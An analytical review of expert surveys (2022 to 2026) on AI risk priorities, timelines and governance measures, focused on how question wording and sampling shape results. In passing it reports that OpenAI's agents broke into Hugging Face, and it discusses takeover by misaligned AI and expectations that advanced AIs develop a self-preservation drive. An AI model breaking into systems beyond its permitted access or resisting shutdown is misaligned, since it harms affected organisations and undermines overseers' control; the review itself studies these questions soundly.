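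Respondents rated the 53 intermediate goals, could suggest others, and estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI. They also gave dates for transformative AI, so an analyst can check whether those who expect it soon favour different goals. Campos argued at about the time of the survey that they should.

The ratings are less useful for learning about priorities, because respondents had no budget to divide and could welcome funding for forty goals at once. Two people might be enthusiastic about audits and a treaty but disagree about which to fund first.

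Rethink Priorities published the survey's design, but readers who wanted the results had to request access to a folder and follow a policy on sharing the information. When a reader asked why the announcement didn't include the findings, Rethink Priorities pointed to a section of the report that explains the policy and said it had approved every request, generally within a day. It later opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept the policy in place. It made this change partly because it had reached the limit on how many people could have individual access, and partly because its view of the risks and benefits had changed.

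Rethink Priorities thought that circulating the ratings widely could do some harm. One plausible worry is that an opponent could present them as the field's agreed agenda, or embarrass a group by showing that its colleagues thought little of its main goal. Restricting circulation also made it hard for people outside the field to challenge the ratings in public.

One finding did become public in *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, where Guest (2023) wrote that many of the measures respondents were excited about seem hard to implement quickly. Guest, who worked at Rethink Priorities, was interested in moments when concern about AI becomes high enough to make extreme measures possible. Such a moment might come after an AI system caused a serious catastrophe, or after AI began to look very powerful. AI might by then be close to causing an existential catastrophe, in which case a measure that takes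 years to implement would come too late. The respondents' favourite goals may therefore be poor ones to start on in an emergency. They could still be good ones to prepare in advance, which was robo's argument for drafting a treaty before anyone wants it.

The survey's timing is its biggest weakness as a guide to the present. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, as the survey period ended. Rethink Priorities later said that ChatGPT and other events had "majorly changed the landscape" by opening policy windows, and that readers might therefore notice odd omissions from the list of goals. Citing what he called anecdotal evidence, Guest thought various audiences had become noticeably more worried about AI in the six months before April 2023. A respondent who considered a goal politically hopeless in October might have considered it achievable by spring.

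The report's list stayed useful for longer than the opinions about it. Two training programmes for people entering the field put the report on their reading lists, and one reader who was exploring AI governance said it showed how much there was to do.

### The 2023 disagreement about sprinting

CEA's 2023 Meta Coordination Forum brought together people who run organisations that support effective altruism. Its organisers also wanted the views of people who specialise in AI safety, so Justen, Base and Li of CEA sent a survey to 54 specialists at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and GovAI. Nineteen replied, of whom eight worked on governance and strategy, eight on technical safety, and three on both. All 19 were concerned about catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

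The most relevant question was whether the next one or two years were such a high-leverage time that the field should "sprint", for instance by spending its resources quickly, or whether leverage would stay as high or rise over five to ten years, in which case the field should pace itself.

About five respondents said that the next few months were a high-leverage time for policy. Four or five said the same about the next one or two years for AI safety in general (four in the published summary, five in the fuller account). About eight preferred to pace the work. If these groups don't overlap, respondents split almost evenly between urgency and pacing the work, with one or two undecided.

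The people who wanted to sprint gave several reasons:

- AI might arrive soon.
- The field would probably have more resources later, so it could afford to spend what it had.
- The British government was about to host an AI summit, and an American election was coming.
- People who joined the debate early could set its terms, and would gain influence that they could use later.

Those who preferred to pace themselves expected a slow take-off, in which AI becomes more powerful gradually instead of in a sudden jump. They also expected further policy windows. Some thought the field was too immature to use a lot of money well, or that interventions would become easier with time.

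Both groups made accurate predictions. Funding grew, so anyone who held money back in 2023 for fear of running out was probably too cautious. But policy windows kept opening, so someone who spent 2023 in training instead of lobbying had plenty of chances to lobby later. By 2026, the largest developers were asking Congress for binding rules.

The question's wording may have made sprinting more popular, because the organisers listed possible reasons to sprint, such as political will being likely to fall, but none to pace. If so, support for pacing was probably a little stronger than the results show. The question also combined two separate issues. A respondent could believe that leverage was unusually high in 2023 and still oppose a sprint, because exhausted staff and depleted funds would be a problem if AI took ten years to arrive.

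Respondents disagreed even more about how much of effective altruism's money and talent should go to AI safety over the next one or two years. The organisers told them to assume that the current share was 30 per cent. The figures they gave ranged from about 20 per cent to about 100 per cent. One respondent, who was not very excited about how the field was using its extra resources, suggested 25 per cent but thought the right figure might be above 30. Another, who expected AI very soon, could imagine anything from somewhat less than the current share to 100 per cent, because it was unclear how much money the field could usefully spend. As in Levin's example, the answer depended on what the next grant would buy as well as on the person's timelines.

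Respondents agreed more about whom the field needed. Overall, they ranked information security experts first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. Governance specialists also put security experts first, and current policymakers second. Technical specialists put security experts level with the doctoral students, and policymakers and academics tied behind them, so they too were keen to recruit people who understood government. Justen and colleagues warn that the differences between these subgroups may mean little because the subgroups are so small.

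The organisers also asked for suggestions for governance work, and respondents suggested computing controls, auditing rules, concrete policy proposals, a ban or pause on AGI, and a ban on openly released language models. Nobody voted on these ideas, so the number of respondents who supported each one is unknown. Complaints about the field were just as varied, and included both too much funding and not enough time.

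Nineteen people are too few to show how common any of these views was. Eight of 19 is 42 per cent, but with a random sample of that size from a large field, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 20 to 64 per cent, and this sample was not random. Justen and colleagues recommend reading the results as the opinions of experts whom experienced CEA staff know well, and note that respondents filled in the survey quickly.

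### The 2026 Summit on Existential Security

CEA's Summit on Existential Security is a small event for leaders in the field of existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees about risk, timelines and resources, and 59 attendees agreed to have their answers published. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the published summary, and staff checked its claims by hand.

The median respondent put the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 at 25 per cent. The mean was higher, at 34 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures, including nine people who answered 70 per cent or above. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent.

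Part of this range comes from different readings of the word "disempowerment", so two people could expect the same events and give quite different probabilities. One respondent did not count it as disempowerment if AI systems replaced today's humans, as long as humans' considered preferences still had a major influence. Another put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and thought a disempowered humanity might still have a good future.

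The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing the work better and more cheaply than people. Such AI counted once it was possible to build, even if employers had not adopted it. The median respondent gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2033, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Among the 48 people who answered an optional question, the median date for a 25 per cent chance was 2030. Several people said their dates would have been earlier if the definition had excluded physical jobs. One put the difference at one to three years and expected robots to be the limiting factor.

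The attendees' 50 per cent dates were fairly close together, the latest being 2045, but they do not show how uncertain each person was. Someone who gave 2033 may well have thought there was a one in ten chance that AGI would take until 2060. Surveys of AI researchers in general have produced later and much more varied dates.

Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak, at −0.25. Differences in timelines account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in risk estimates, so attendees who agreed about when AGI would arrive still disagreed a lot about how dangerous it would be.

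### More work on human takeover

The organisers then asked whether, "on the current margin", the community should direct more or fewer resources towards various risks. The answer scale ran from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more".

AI-enabled human takeover had the most support, with a mean of +0.78. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more work on it. "Better futures" work, which tries to improve the long-term future beyond ensuring survival, scored +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI, traditionally the field's main concern, scored −0.14, meaning that respondents leaned slightly towards giving it fewer resources.

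The mean score is only slightly negative. If all 59 people answered, eight of them answering one step higher would have brought it to about zero. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who gave a later date leaned substantially towards less and accounted for almost all of the negative score.

This pattern roughly matches Taylor and MacAskill's view, published the month before, that an early arrival of AGI favours work on preventing AI takeover over work on what comes afterwards. But there are simpler explanations. Attendees who expected AGI later also tended to think the overall risk was lower. They may have expected companies to solve alignment in the extra time, or thought that work on misaligned AI already had enough people. An organiser could ask respondents whether they would change their answer if they learned that AGI would arrive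 in 2029. Those who said no would have a reason other than timing for their view.

Some comments suggest that neglectedness strongly influenced the scores. One respondent thought all the risks deserved much more support, so used the scale to show which were most neglected. Another expected national security agencies to deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism in the near term, and wanted the field to focus on authoritarian government instead, because those agencies are more likely to be the source of that danger.

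The survey gave respondents no separate way to support a slowdown. One respondent wanted to make a pause or moratorium its own category and give it "much more" because the alternatives looked so fragile to them. Anyone who shared that view could express it only through the score for misaligned AI, so the low score in that category is poor evidence about support for a pause.

Respondents could also choose, from a list of 14 sub-fields, up to three that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy came first, followed by policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth, and 15 per cent of the 58 people who answered chose it.

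Few attendees saw technical research as one of the three biggest gaps in resources, even at an event full of people who worry about AI. They may still think it is important, because the question was about additional resources and technical safety already has far more money than advocacy does. Someone who wanted half of all funding to go to technical work might still choose three other sub-fields if they believed it already received that much.

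One respondent preferred institutional work because, if AI causes a serious accident short of an existential catastrophe, the public and government response may depend heavily on what people have prepared beforehand. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Amodei began arguing for a slower pace soon afterwards. This was the kind of opportunity the respondent had described, but the survey cannot show whether any preparation improved the response.

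Attendees also circulated memos, which showed more agreement than the survey. According to the organisers' summary, the memo writers broadly agreed that the field was short of talent rather than money, and that voluntary safety commitments needed independent oversight. They disagreed about how well alignment was going. Some thought researchers had largely dealt with the worrying signs in recent models, while others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would pose an existential risk in more capable models. They also argued about whether having AI do alignment research is a real strategy or, as one side put it, building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

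### Criticism of the Summit survey

Readers soon questioned whether the answers represented the field. One critic argued that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for belonging to one cluster of opinion, centred on effective altruism and a few shared offices. The organisers had then recommended memos by prominent members of that cluster, several of which argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover. Attendees went on to call for more of this work, and the published summary described them as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety. The critic called this an echo chamber and guessed that the invited cluster accounted for about 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

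Ollie Rodriguez, an organiser who had also helped to run the 2023 survey under the name Ollie Base, agreed that the agenda included talks on human takeover, that some of the most popular memos emphasised it, and that some people answered the survey after reading them. But Rodriguez thought the effect was smaller than the critic implied. The organisers had highlighted certain memos only at first, and soon ranked memos by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks from aligned AI got many votes, while some that the organisers had highlighted got fewer. Rodriguez did not have the full data to hand, but also thought that many people had probably answered before they read the memos or saw the full agenda.

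The votes are weak evidence against the criticism. They show that attendees liked the memos, but people may vote for an argument because it has just persuaded them. The timing of the answers would be much better evidence. If those who replied before the memos were posted gave human takeover about the same score as those who replied later, the reading list probably had little effect on the score.

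Even that comparison would not address the complaint about who was invited. Rodriguez agreed that the guests shared a set of views, but thought this was fair for an event about existential risk. Another reader objected that other groups also care about existential risk, and named the circles around MIRI, Pause AI, Anthropic and academic machine learning, as well as a looser group that studies the social and political side of AI safety. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of these five groups were decently represented.

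The same reader was more concerned about averaging. The reader thought each circle has only a few real leaders, so an average over 59 people mixes their opinions with those of many others. The reader preferred to judge an event's diversity by whether it included the strongest critics of the consensus from each circle, and guessed that the Summit would do moderately well on this test. The objection is fair if the aim is to learn what the most influential thinkers believe. It matters less to a funder who wants to know how the people running organisations will spend their money, since many of those people are not original thinkers either.

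Selection probably also affected the estimates of risk and of when AGI will arrive. People who think that AI is safe, or that AGI is far away, seldom become leaders in AI safety. As one commenter noted, those who worry mainly about present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. The median risk estimate of 25 per cent is therefore mainly evidence of the assumptions these leaders use to choose projects, and provides almost no evidence of the actual risk.

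### Two readings of "on the margin"

The critic also thought attendees had understood the question about resources in two ways. Some may have assumed the budget would grow and said that everything deserved more. Others may have assumed a fixed budget and felt they had to rate something lower.

Respondents' assumptions about the budget could affect the mean score even if they all agreed. Suppose 58 people all think that both kinds of takeover deserve new money but that human takeover is more neglected. Twenty-five assume a growing budget and give misaligned AI +1. The other 33 assume a fixed budget and give it −1 to pay for work on human takeover. The mean is −0.14, the same as the Summit's, although all 58 would welcome more money for misaligned AI.

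The two readings can therefore explain the slightly negative score. They don't easily explain why human takeover scored almost a full point higher, since the people in the example prefer it under either reading. They also don't explain the split by timelines, unless people with later AGI dates were for some reason more likely to imagine a fixed budget. The comparisons between risks and between groups are thus more reliable than the sign of any one score.

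Justen and colleagues had a similar problem in 2023, when they asked whether the field should do more or less outreach to various groups. They explained in a footnote that "less" meant the effort would be better spent elsewhere, but that some respondents might have taken it to mean the outreach was harmful. The organisers in 2026 could have avoided the newer ambiguity by asking respondents to divide 100 points among the risks, and asking separately how much the total should grow.

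### What has changed since 2022

The three surveys differ in almost every respect that matters for a comparison.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 107 people with knowledge of longtermist AI governance | 19 AI safety experts known to CEA staff | 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk |
| Main question about priorities | How would you feel about funding for each of 53 goals? | Should the field sprint for one or two years, or pace itself for five to ten? | Which risks and sub-fields should get more resources? |
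| Level of AI in the question on dates | Transformative AI | No published dates | AI able to automate over 90 per cent of roles in the 2025 economy |
| Main limit on what the answers show | No budget to divide | Very few replies | One cluster of opinion, and an ambiguous question |

The surveys suggest that the subject of the argument has changed. In 2023 the organisers treated AI safety as a single cause and asked how much effective altruism should spend on it, and how fast. By 2026 they were asking people which dangers within AI to prioritise, such as an AI takeover or a coup. Rodriguez said that disagreements over how the AI safety community was allocating its resources had partly motivated the 2026 survey.

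A shortage of suitable people is the clearest concern common to 2023 and 2026, even though the questions differed. In 2023 many respondents wanted senior recruits with recognised expertise, and in 2026 one attendee argued that experienced people who could found and lead organisations were much more important than more programmes for juniors. CEA staff chose both groups, so the similarity may partly reflect who the staff know.

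The surveys can't establish whether enthusiasm has moved from technical research to advocacy, or from work on AI takeover to work on human takeover, because a change in the mix of respondents can produce the same results. Suppose that 70 per cent of governance specialists and 40 per cent of technical researchers favour more advocacy. A survey with equal numbers of each would find 55 per cent support. If four fifths of the next sample worked on governance, support would appear to rise to 64 per cent, although nobody had changed their mind.

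The dates are also hard to compare, because someone might expect AI to change civilisation drastically several years before or after robots can do a plumber's job. If the median date for transformative AI in 2022 had been 2040, for example, the Summit's 2033 might mean that people now expect faster progress, that the Summit used an easier threshold, or that it attracted people with shorter timelines.

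The surveys in between do not help fill the gap. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* covered 25 forum attendees, but it was about the funding needs of organisations that support effective altruism and the skills they wanted to hire.

Measuring change would require asking the same people the same questions twice. The 2022 survey would be the best starting point, since it has the most respondents and a detailed list of goals. Rethink Priorities once suggested that it might run a follow-up after a year or two. Even if only half of the original 107 replied, their new ratings would show which goals had gained or lost support among people who were in the field before ChatGPT. Surveying newcomers separately would show whether the field's priorities had shifted because people changed their minds or because new people had joined.

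## Surveys of wider groups of experts

Rethink Priorities and CEA surveyed people already working on AI risk or close to it. Since 2023, seven other surveys have covered wider groups, including European officials, machine learning academics, foreign policy analysts and retired American generals. Their results look contradictory because they depend on the kind of question asked. Experts approve of nearly all measures when they judge them one at a time, but disagree widely when they have to choose between them. The order in which they rank the options can also depend on how the organisers phrased the choice.

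### Asking whether a measure is good

GovAI ran an early approval survey in April and May 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do.

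On average, 85 per cent of respondents agreed with each statement and fewer than 5 per cent disagreed. The statement that drew the most disagreement, at 16 per cent, was that companies should not release a model much more capable than any existing one. Notifying rival companies before a release was the only practice without majority support. About 42 per cent supported it, and most of the rest were neutral or did not know.

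The wording explains some of this agreement. One statement called for "appropriate safety restrictions", another for "adequate measures" against espionage, and a third for a pause in training if a company finds "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Someone who thinks present restrictions are excessive can agree with the first, because lighter ones might be appropriate. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement, but they see this as an advantage, since others can work out the details of practices that have broad support. The statements also gave no dates, so a respondent who wanted audits at once and one who wanted them only when AGI was close could both agree that companies should commission them.

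The statement about pausing scored 1.6 on a scale from −2 to +2. Anthropic promised something similar later that year and dropped the promise in 2026. Respondents were not asked how much business a company should lose to keep such a promise.

About half the respondents worked at AI companies, and they agreed with the statements more than the academics did (1.54 against 1.16). They seemed less keen on notifying a government before releasing a model (0.5 against 1.5), but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. They were probably not typical of their companies, because the organisers had looked for people with a record in AGI safety and governance. *New Survey*, the summary by Schuett and colleagues, lists 33 participants who agreed to be named, including Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Ord, so this group overlaps with the specialists whom CEA and Rethink Priorities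 consulted. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge leaving out safety engineers and people from aviation and nuclear power, who have more experience of making such practices work.

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination to take a survey, and 76 completed it. Respondents judged whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of large-scale risk named in the European Union's AI Act. Depending on the risk, 62 to 87 per cent thought that outside audits before release would do so, and 70 to 91 per cent thought the same of reporting safety incidents and sharing security information.

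Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. These assumptions remove most of what practitioners argue about. A former official who thinks audits would work under a competent regulator, but does not expect there to be one, would count as a supporter. Uuk and colleagues warn that someone who agrees a measure would be effective may still oppose it because of its cost.

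Respondents also had to pick the ten measures, out of 27, that would work best together. Almost two thirds included outside audits, well above the roughly 37 per cent expected if they had picked at random. Uuk and colleagues recommend eight measures to policymakers, partly because more than 40 per cent of respondents picked each of them, but a measure that only just passed 40 per cent did little better than chance.

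Prohibiting high-stakes uses of AI ranked higher in the lists of ten than in the separate ratings, and access for approved outside researchers ranked lower. Uuk and colleagues suggest that a prohibition may work best alongside other measures, but add that respondents may have answered a complex survey inconsistently. Prohibitions may also divide respondents, and a measure with many doubters and some devoted supporters can get a low approval score but still appear in many lists of ten.

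People from industry made up 17 per cent of those approached but only 8 per cent of those who replied. Uuk and colleagues did not approach specialists in jobs, education or the creative industries. Their results are also not fully independent of GovAI's, because they took many of their measures from the 2023 list and Noemi Dreksler worked on both studies.

By 2026, OpenAI was asking Congress to impose duties that resemble several of the measures near the top of the two surveys' lists. The surveys can show a legislator whether many experts object to audits, but they are much less useful to one who has time to pass only a single bill.

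### An invented example

In this invented example, Amina, Boris, Chen, Dolores and Emil all approve of outside audits, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and better protection of AI models against theft. Amina and Boris would start with audits because they do not trust companies to test their own models. Dolores and Emil would start with protection against theft because an audit does not restrain someone who steals the model. Chen would start with incident reporting, which requires few resources and might show what else needs doing.

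| | Audits | Incident reports | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina's ranking | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Boris's ranking | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Chen's ranking | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Dolores's ranking | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Emil's ranking | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| People who approve | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| People who put it first | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| People who put it in their top two | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

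The same experts, with the same opinions, can produce different survey results depending on what the organiser asks. If the organiser asks only whether they approve of each intervention, the results will show a consensus. If each expert names a single favourite, incident reports will come last, but if each names two, or the organiser averages their rankings, incident reports will come first.

A funder who followed the average would start with a measure that four of the five consider second best. That is a reasonable compromise if there will eventually be money for all three measures, but a poor choice if there is money for only one and either Amina or Dolores is right about where the danger is.

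### Asking what comes first

The think tank Demos Helsinki ran a Policy Delphi on European AI governance in 2024. A Policy Delphi is a Delphi study meant to map disagreements instead of settling them. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers invited 203 experts and that 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. They were mostly academics, think tank staff and officials of the European Commission and Parliament.

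In the first round, respondents ranked five aspects of AI governance by importance. Citizen participation came last, although several respondents praised it in their comments.

| Aspect | Average rank | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, fairness and trustworthiness | 2.81 | 4 |
| Regulating computing power and data | 3.00 | 2 |
| Safety of advanced models | 3.00 | 0 |
| Reducing concentration of power | 3.05 | 2 |
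| Citizen participation | 3.14 | 3 |

Ojanen and colleagues suggest that experts like democratic input but put technical measures first when they have to rank, perhaps because these seem more feasible. The averages are too close together to need this explanation. Random rankings would give every aspect an average of about 3. If two of the 21 respondents had moved citizen participation from last place to first, it would have ranked first overall.

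The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, is more informative than the average. On a scale from 1 to 5, a range of 4 means that at least a quarter of respondents ranked transparency first and at least a quarter ranked it last. Transparency, the "winner", was therefore also the most divisive of the five aspects. A range of 0 means that more than half of respondents ranked the safety of advanced models third. Few ranked it first or last, which its average does not show.

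Citizen participation appeared much more popular in answers to other questions in the same round. Respondents rated new ways for citizens to take part at an average of 4.14 out of 5 for desirability, though only 2.82 for probability. When asked to choose the three most important gaps in the EU's approach, 45 per cent included the lack of such participation and 23 per cent included insufficient emphasis on the safety of advanced models. The ranking had put safety above participation. These results are not necessarily inconsistent, because someone can think safety is more important and also think that the AI Act already deals with it better. The order of priorities at the Summit on Existential Security also differed depending on whether the question was about what was missing or what mattered.

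Respondents found ranking difficult. Some said they considered many of the options equally important, and Ojanen and colleagues dropped ranking questions from the second round. The researchers also had to discard a question that asked for separate importance ratings, because some respondents had used each number only once, as if they were ranking.

At most two people from industry took part in either round, which probably helps explain why 80 per cent in the second round opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation. This Delphi study also can't show whether experts persuade one another, because Ojanen and colleagues did not give the panel the detailed first-round results to reconsider, and seven of the 19 people in the second round were new.

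A ranking can also come from people who never ranked anything. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, a report for IAPS, listed 105 areas of technical research and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew about. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 did so. They used a five-point scale to say how far they agreed with two statements about each area:

- Solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage (importance).
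- An extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress (tractability).

O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied each area's average scores for importance and tractability to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. Forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow came first with 21.25, from 5 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. But only three people had rated its importance. If one of them had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have fallen to sixth.

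Detecting hidden abilities in models actually ranked sixth. That result is firmer, because 16 people rated the area and their answers varied little. Raters disagreed most about building AI systems that engineers can verify are safe. The 12 people who rated this work gave scores with an average variance of 2.8, compared with about 2 for numbers picked at random from 1 to 5.

The formula also affects the ranking, as it favours areas that score fairly well on both importance and tractability. Controlling access to AI systems scored 4.75 for importance, one of the highest figures, but only 2.75 for tractability, for a combined score of 13.1. A funder with $100 million might consider the same problem quite tractable, so this ranking may be a better guide for small funders than for one the size of Coefficient Giving.

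O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 areas that had too few ratings, including every area under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability. One of these was methods for reducing concentration of power, which attendees at the 2026 Summit would probably have wanted to fund. Its absence shows only that few people who knew the subject replied. The survey also deliberately left out governance research, so its results cannot be used to choose between a technical project and a law.

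### Asking which risks are worst

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked about risks rather than interventions. Their three-round Delphi study ran between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. Participants considered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons.

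For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of reaching that level. If companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, only five stayed above 10 per cent.

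Those efforts changed the ranking of the risks as well as their level. The figure for AI systems with dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent. The figure for competitive dynamics, in which companies or states release unsafe systems because they are racing, fell from 16.6 to 7 per cent. Both drops are about ten points, so a funder interested in how much risk an effort removes has little reason to prefer work on dangerous capabilities, although they are the larger risk with or without those efforts. Environmental harm was among the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent.

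These reductions are hard to attribute to particular measures. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the efforts short, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. One expert might have estimated the effect of a strict licensing law, and another the effect of better staff training. They also did not ask experts which measures would work.

The experts disagreed more when they had to choose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most popular answer, but only 26.8 per cent of the panel included it. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so there was some agreement. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but 20th for average severity. Part of that gap may come from who answered each question, because everyone could choose from all 24 risks but rated the severity only of those within their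 expertise.

The panel also considered both the developers of general-purpose AI and governments highly or primarily responsible for dealing with most of the risks. Experts could give several actors the top rating, so the ratings do not show who must act if the others fail to, which is a question legislators have to settle.

The estimates of catastrophe can't be compared with the Summit attendees' risk estimates, because a loss of $100 billion is far from extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that worried people may be more likely to volunteer for such a study. About 79 per cent of the panel came from Europe or North America. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, so some averages are much more reliable than others.

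### Asking what will happen

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (Brandt and Segal) reports that 46 per cent expected only a few actors to be able to develop frontier AI, while the other 54 per cent expected that ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Few gave an answer between the two, so an average would describe a future that hardly anyone expects.

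Brandt and Segal think the split probably comes from two views of the technology: either better models will keep needing more data and computing power, which only a few organisations will be able to afford, or someone will find a much cheaper method that many can afford. The definition of frontier capabilities may also have contributed. CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, described them as the leading edge, which excludes a laboratory that can only match the best model of two years earlier. A respondent who thinks mainly about danger might still have counted that laboratory.

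People who expect only a few developers can put most of their effort into rules that bind those few, while people who expect dozens, some of them beyond the reach of any treaty, have more reason to agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about strengthening society's defences. The small majority who expected dozens is weak evidence for that view, because the respondents were foreign policy experts and the dispute is mostly about engineering.

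They agreed much more about government. Over 80 per cent expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5 per cent thought that domestic institutions would keep pace with AI. More than 70 per cent named a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change. These answers are predictions, which can differ greatly from preferences. In the European Delphi, 86 per cent considered strong global governance by 2030 desirable, but only 28 per cent thought it likely.

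The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), another American think tank, surveyed 111 national security professionals between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and serving officials, and that 93 per cent had engaged with AI policy. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the views of officials who have never dealt with AI, and none about the views of officials in other countries.

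The gap between approving and ranking also appears in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), where 87 per cent of respondents thought that AI can infer sensitive information from public or commercially available data, but only 6 per cent put this among the top three threats to national security. IST suggests that a lack of technical expertise may partly explain this. But the low ranking may not be a mistake, because a respondent can believe that AI is good at such inference and still think that three other threats are worse. For example, 72 per cent put misuse by adversaries, such as to build biological or cyber weapons, in their top three. Respondents may also have seen inference partly as an advantage, since 73 per cent considered intelligence analysis a promising use of AI.

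IST also asked about a catastrophe that would kill at least 10 million people by 2050. Forty per cent of respondents put the chance at 5 per cent or more, yet 61 per cent said the probability of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21 per cent of them put the chance below 5 per cent but still at or above the level they would accept. This matters for the debate over national advantage because people with a low tolerance for risk can oppose a race without sharing MIRI's view of the danger.

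The results for specialist groups are less reliable. Of the 25 experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 13 (52 per cent) thought AI helped attackers more in chemical and biological warfare. The majority would have been lost if one of them had answered differently. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, paid for the survey. IST worked on it with the Forecasting Research Institute, which is some reassurance about the questions.

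The survey closed before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led it, is sure that incidents like this would have influenced the results. Such incidents would probably have made loss of control look more urgent, but it is harder to guess whether they would have made anyone less willing to race China.

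## Studies of why experts disagree

A few researchers have studied the causes of disagreement, using a survey that compared what people believe with what they know, a set of long interviews, an eight-week exchange between opponents, and an essay that two rival groups of forecasters wrote together. Most of this work concerns how dangerous AI is or how fast it will progress. It may not explain why practitioners rank interventions differently, because people who agree about a risk can still disagree about the remedy.

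### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. About two thirds were academics. About 9 per cent worked on AI safety, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. Roughly one in ten recipients replied to Field's emails.

Respondents rated nine statements based on objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation and to think that technical researchers should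 be concerned about catastrophe.

These are tendencies, and many respondents held a mixture of views. For example, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

Field also asked when people should build AGI, which is the closest the survey came to a question about interventions. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 out of 5 on average, while those who wanted nobody ever to build it rated it 1.8. Perhaps confidence in the off switch makes people willing to go faster, but people who already want AGI soon also have a motive to believe the off switch will work.

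Respondents who knew more about AI safety research tended to be more concerned about AI risk. One of the terms Field asked about was instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being turned off. 21 per cent of respondents knew the idea at least fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

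The correlation between reading about AI safety and being worried is weak, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. It also doesn't show that reading makes people worry, because people who already worry have more reason to read about AI safety.

The few safety researchers in the sample could also have produced the correlation by themselves. Their average agreement with the statement that risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. These figures imply a correlation of about −0.42 between being a safety researcher and agreeing with the statement. If being a safety researcher also has a correlation of 0.55 with knowing about instrumental convergence, which is plausible, the product of the two is −0.23, and Field's result would appear even if knowing the term made no difference to anyone else's opinion. Repeating the calculation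 without the safety researchers would test this.

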